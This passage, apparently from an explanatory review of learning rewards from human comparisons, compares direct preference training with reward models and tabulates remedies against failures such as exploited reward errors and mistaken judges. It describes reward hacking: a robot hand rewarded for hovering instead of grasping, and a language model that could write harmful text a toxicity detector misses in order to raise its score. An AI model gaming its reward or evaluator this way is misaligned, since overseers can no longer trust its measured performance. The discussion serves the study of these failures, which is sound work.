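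Contrastive learning from a fixed dataset does not have this protection. The policy network has to generalise to situations that the labels do not cover, and it can pick up the same spurious correlations as a reward network. It is less likely to exploit the resulting errors, because it is not then trained to search for high reward. Still, language models trained directly on comparisons also improved at first and then got worse as training moved them further from their starting point.

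Neither approach helps when the judge is mistaken. If she prefers a hovering hand to a failed grasp, SP3O makes hovering more likely, even without a reward model. Assmus and colleagues' language-model experiment could not have detected this kind of problem, because the same automatic toxicity detector chose the preferred sentences and measured the results. If the model had learned to write harmful text that the detector missed, its score would have improved.

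Removing the reward model means people can no longer inspect it, test it by relearning or use it to train another agent. For now, the reasons to use these methods are simpler training and better performance in long tasks, not safety from reward hacking.

### Remedies and failures compared

The table shows how each remedy affects four kinds of failure. "Should" and "could" mark effects that are inferred from how a remedy works and that no experiment described here has tested.

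| Remedy | Labels miss later behaviour (Pong rally) | Agent exploits an error in the learned reward (near misses, spinning arm) | Judge is consistently mistaken (hovering hand) | Comparisons omit part of the goal (Seaquest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels throughout training | Works | Usually works while labelling continues | No help | No help |
| Choosing clips by disagreement | Mixed results | Misses errors that all models share | No help | No help |
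| Averaging reward models | Could help if the models' errors differ | Works in a grid world, little gain on a language model | No help | No help |
| Discounting uncertain rewards | Could help if the estimates disagree | Works in grid worlds with simulated ratings | Helps only if judges disagree | No help |
| Penalty for leaving known behaviour | Should help only with a good base policy | Works with a good base policy and the right strength | Could help if the base policy rarely shows the mistaken behaviour | No help |
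| Repairing a hand-written reward | Works in simulation | Works in simulation, may fail under longer training | No help | Could help if the hand-written part supplies what is missing |
| Training without a reward model | Should help only with fresh labels | Not tested on robots, still occurs in language models | No help | Depends on the preference model |
| Better views and instructions for judges | No help | No help | Helped with the robot hand, by OpenAI's account | Partial help in a delivery game |
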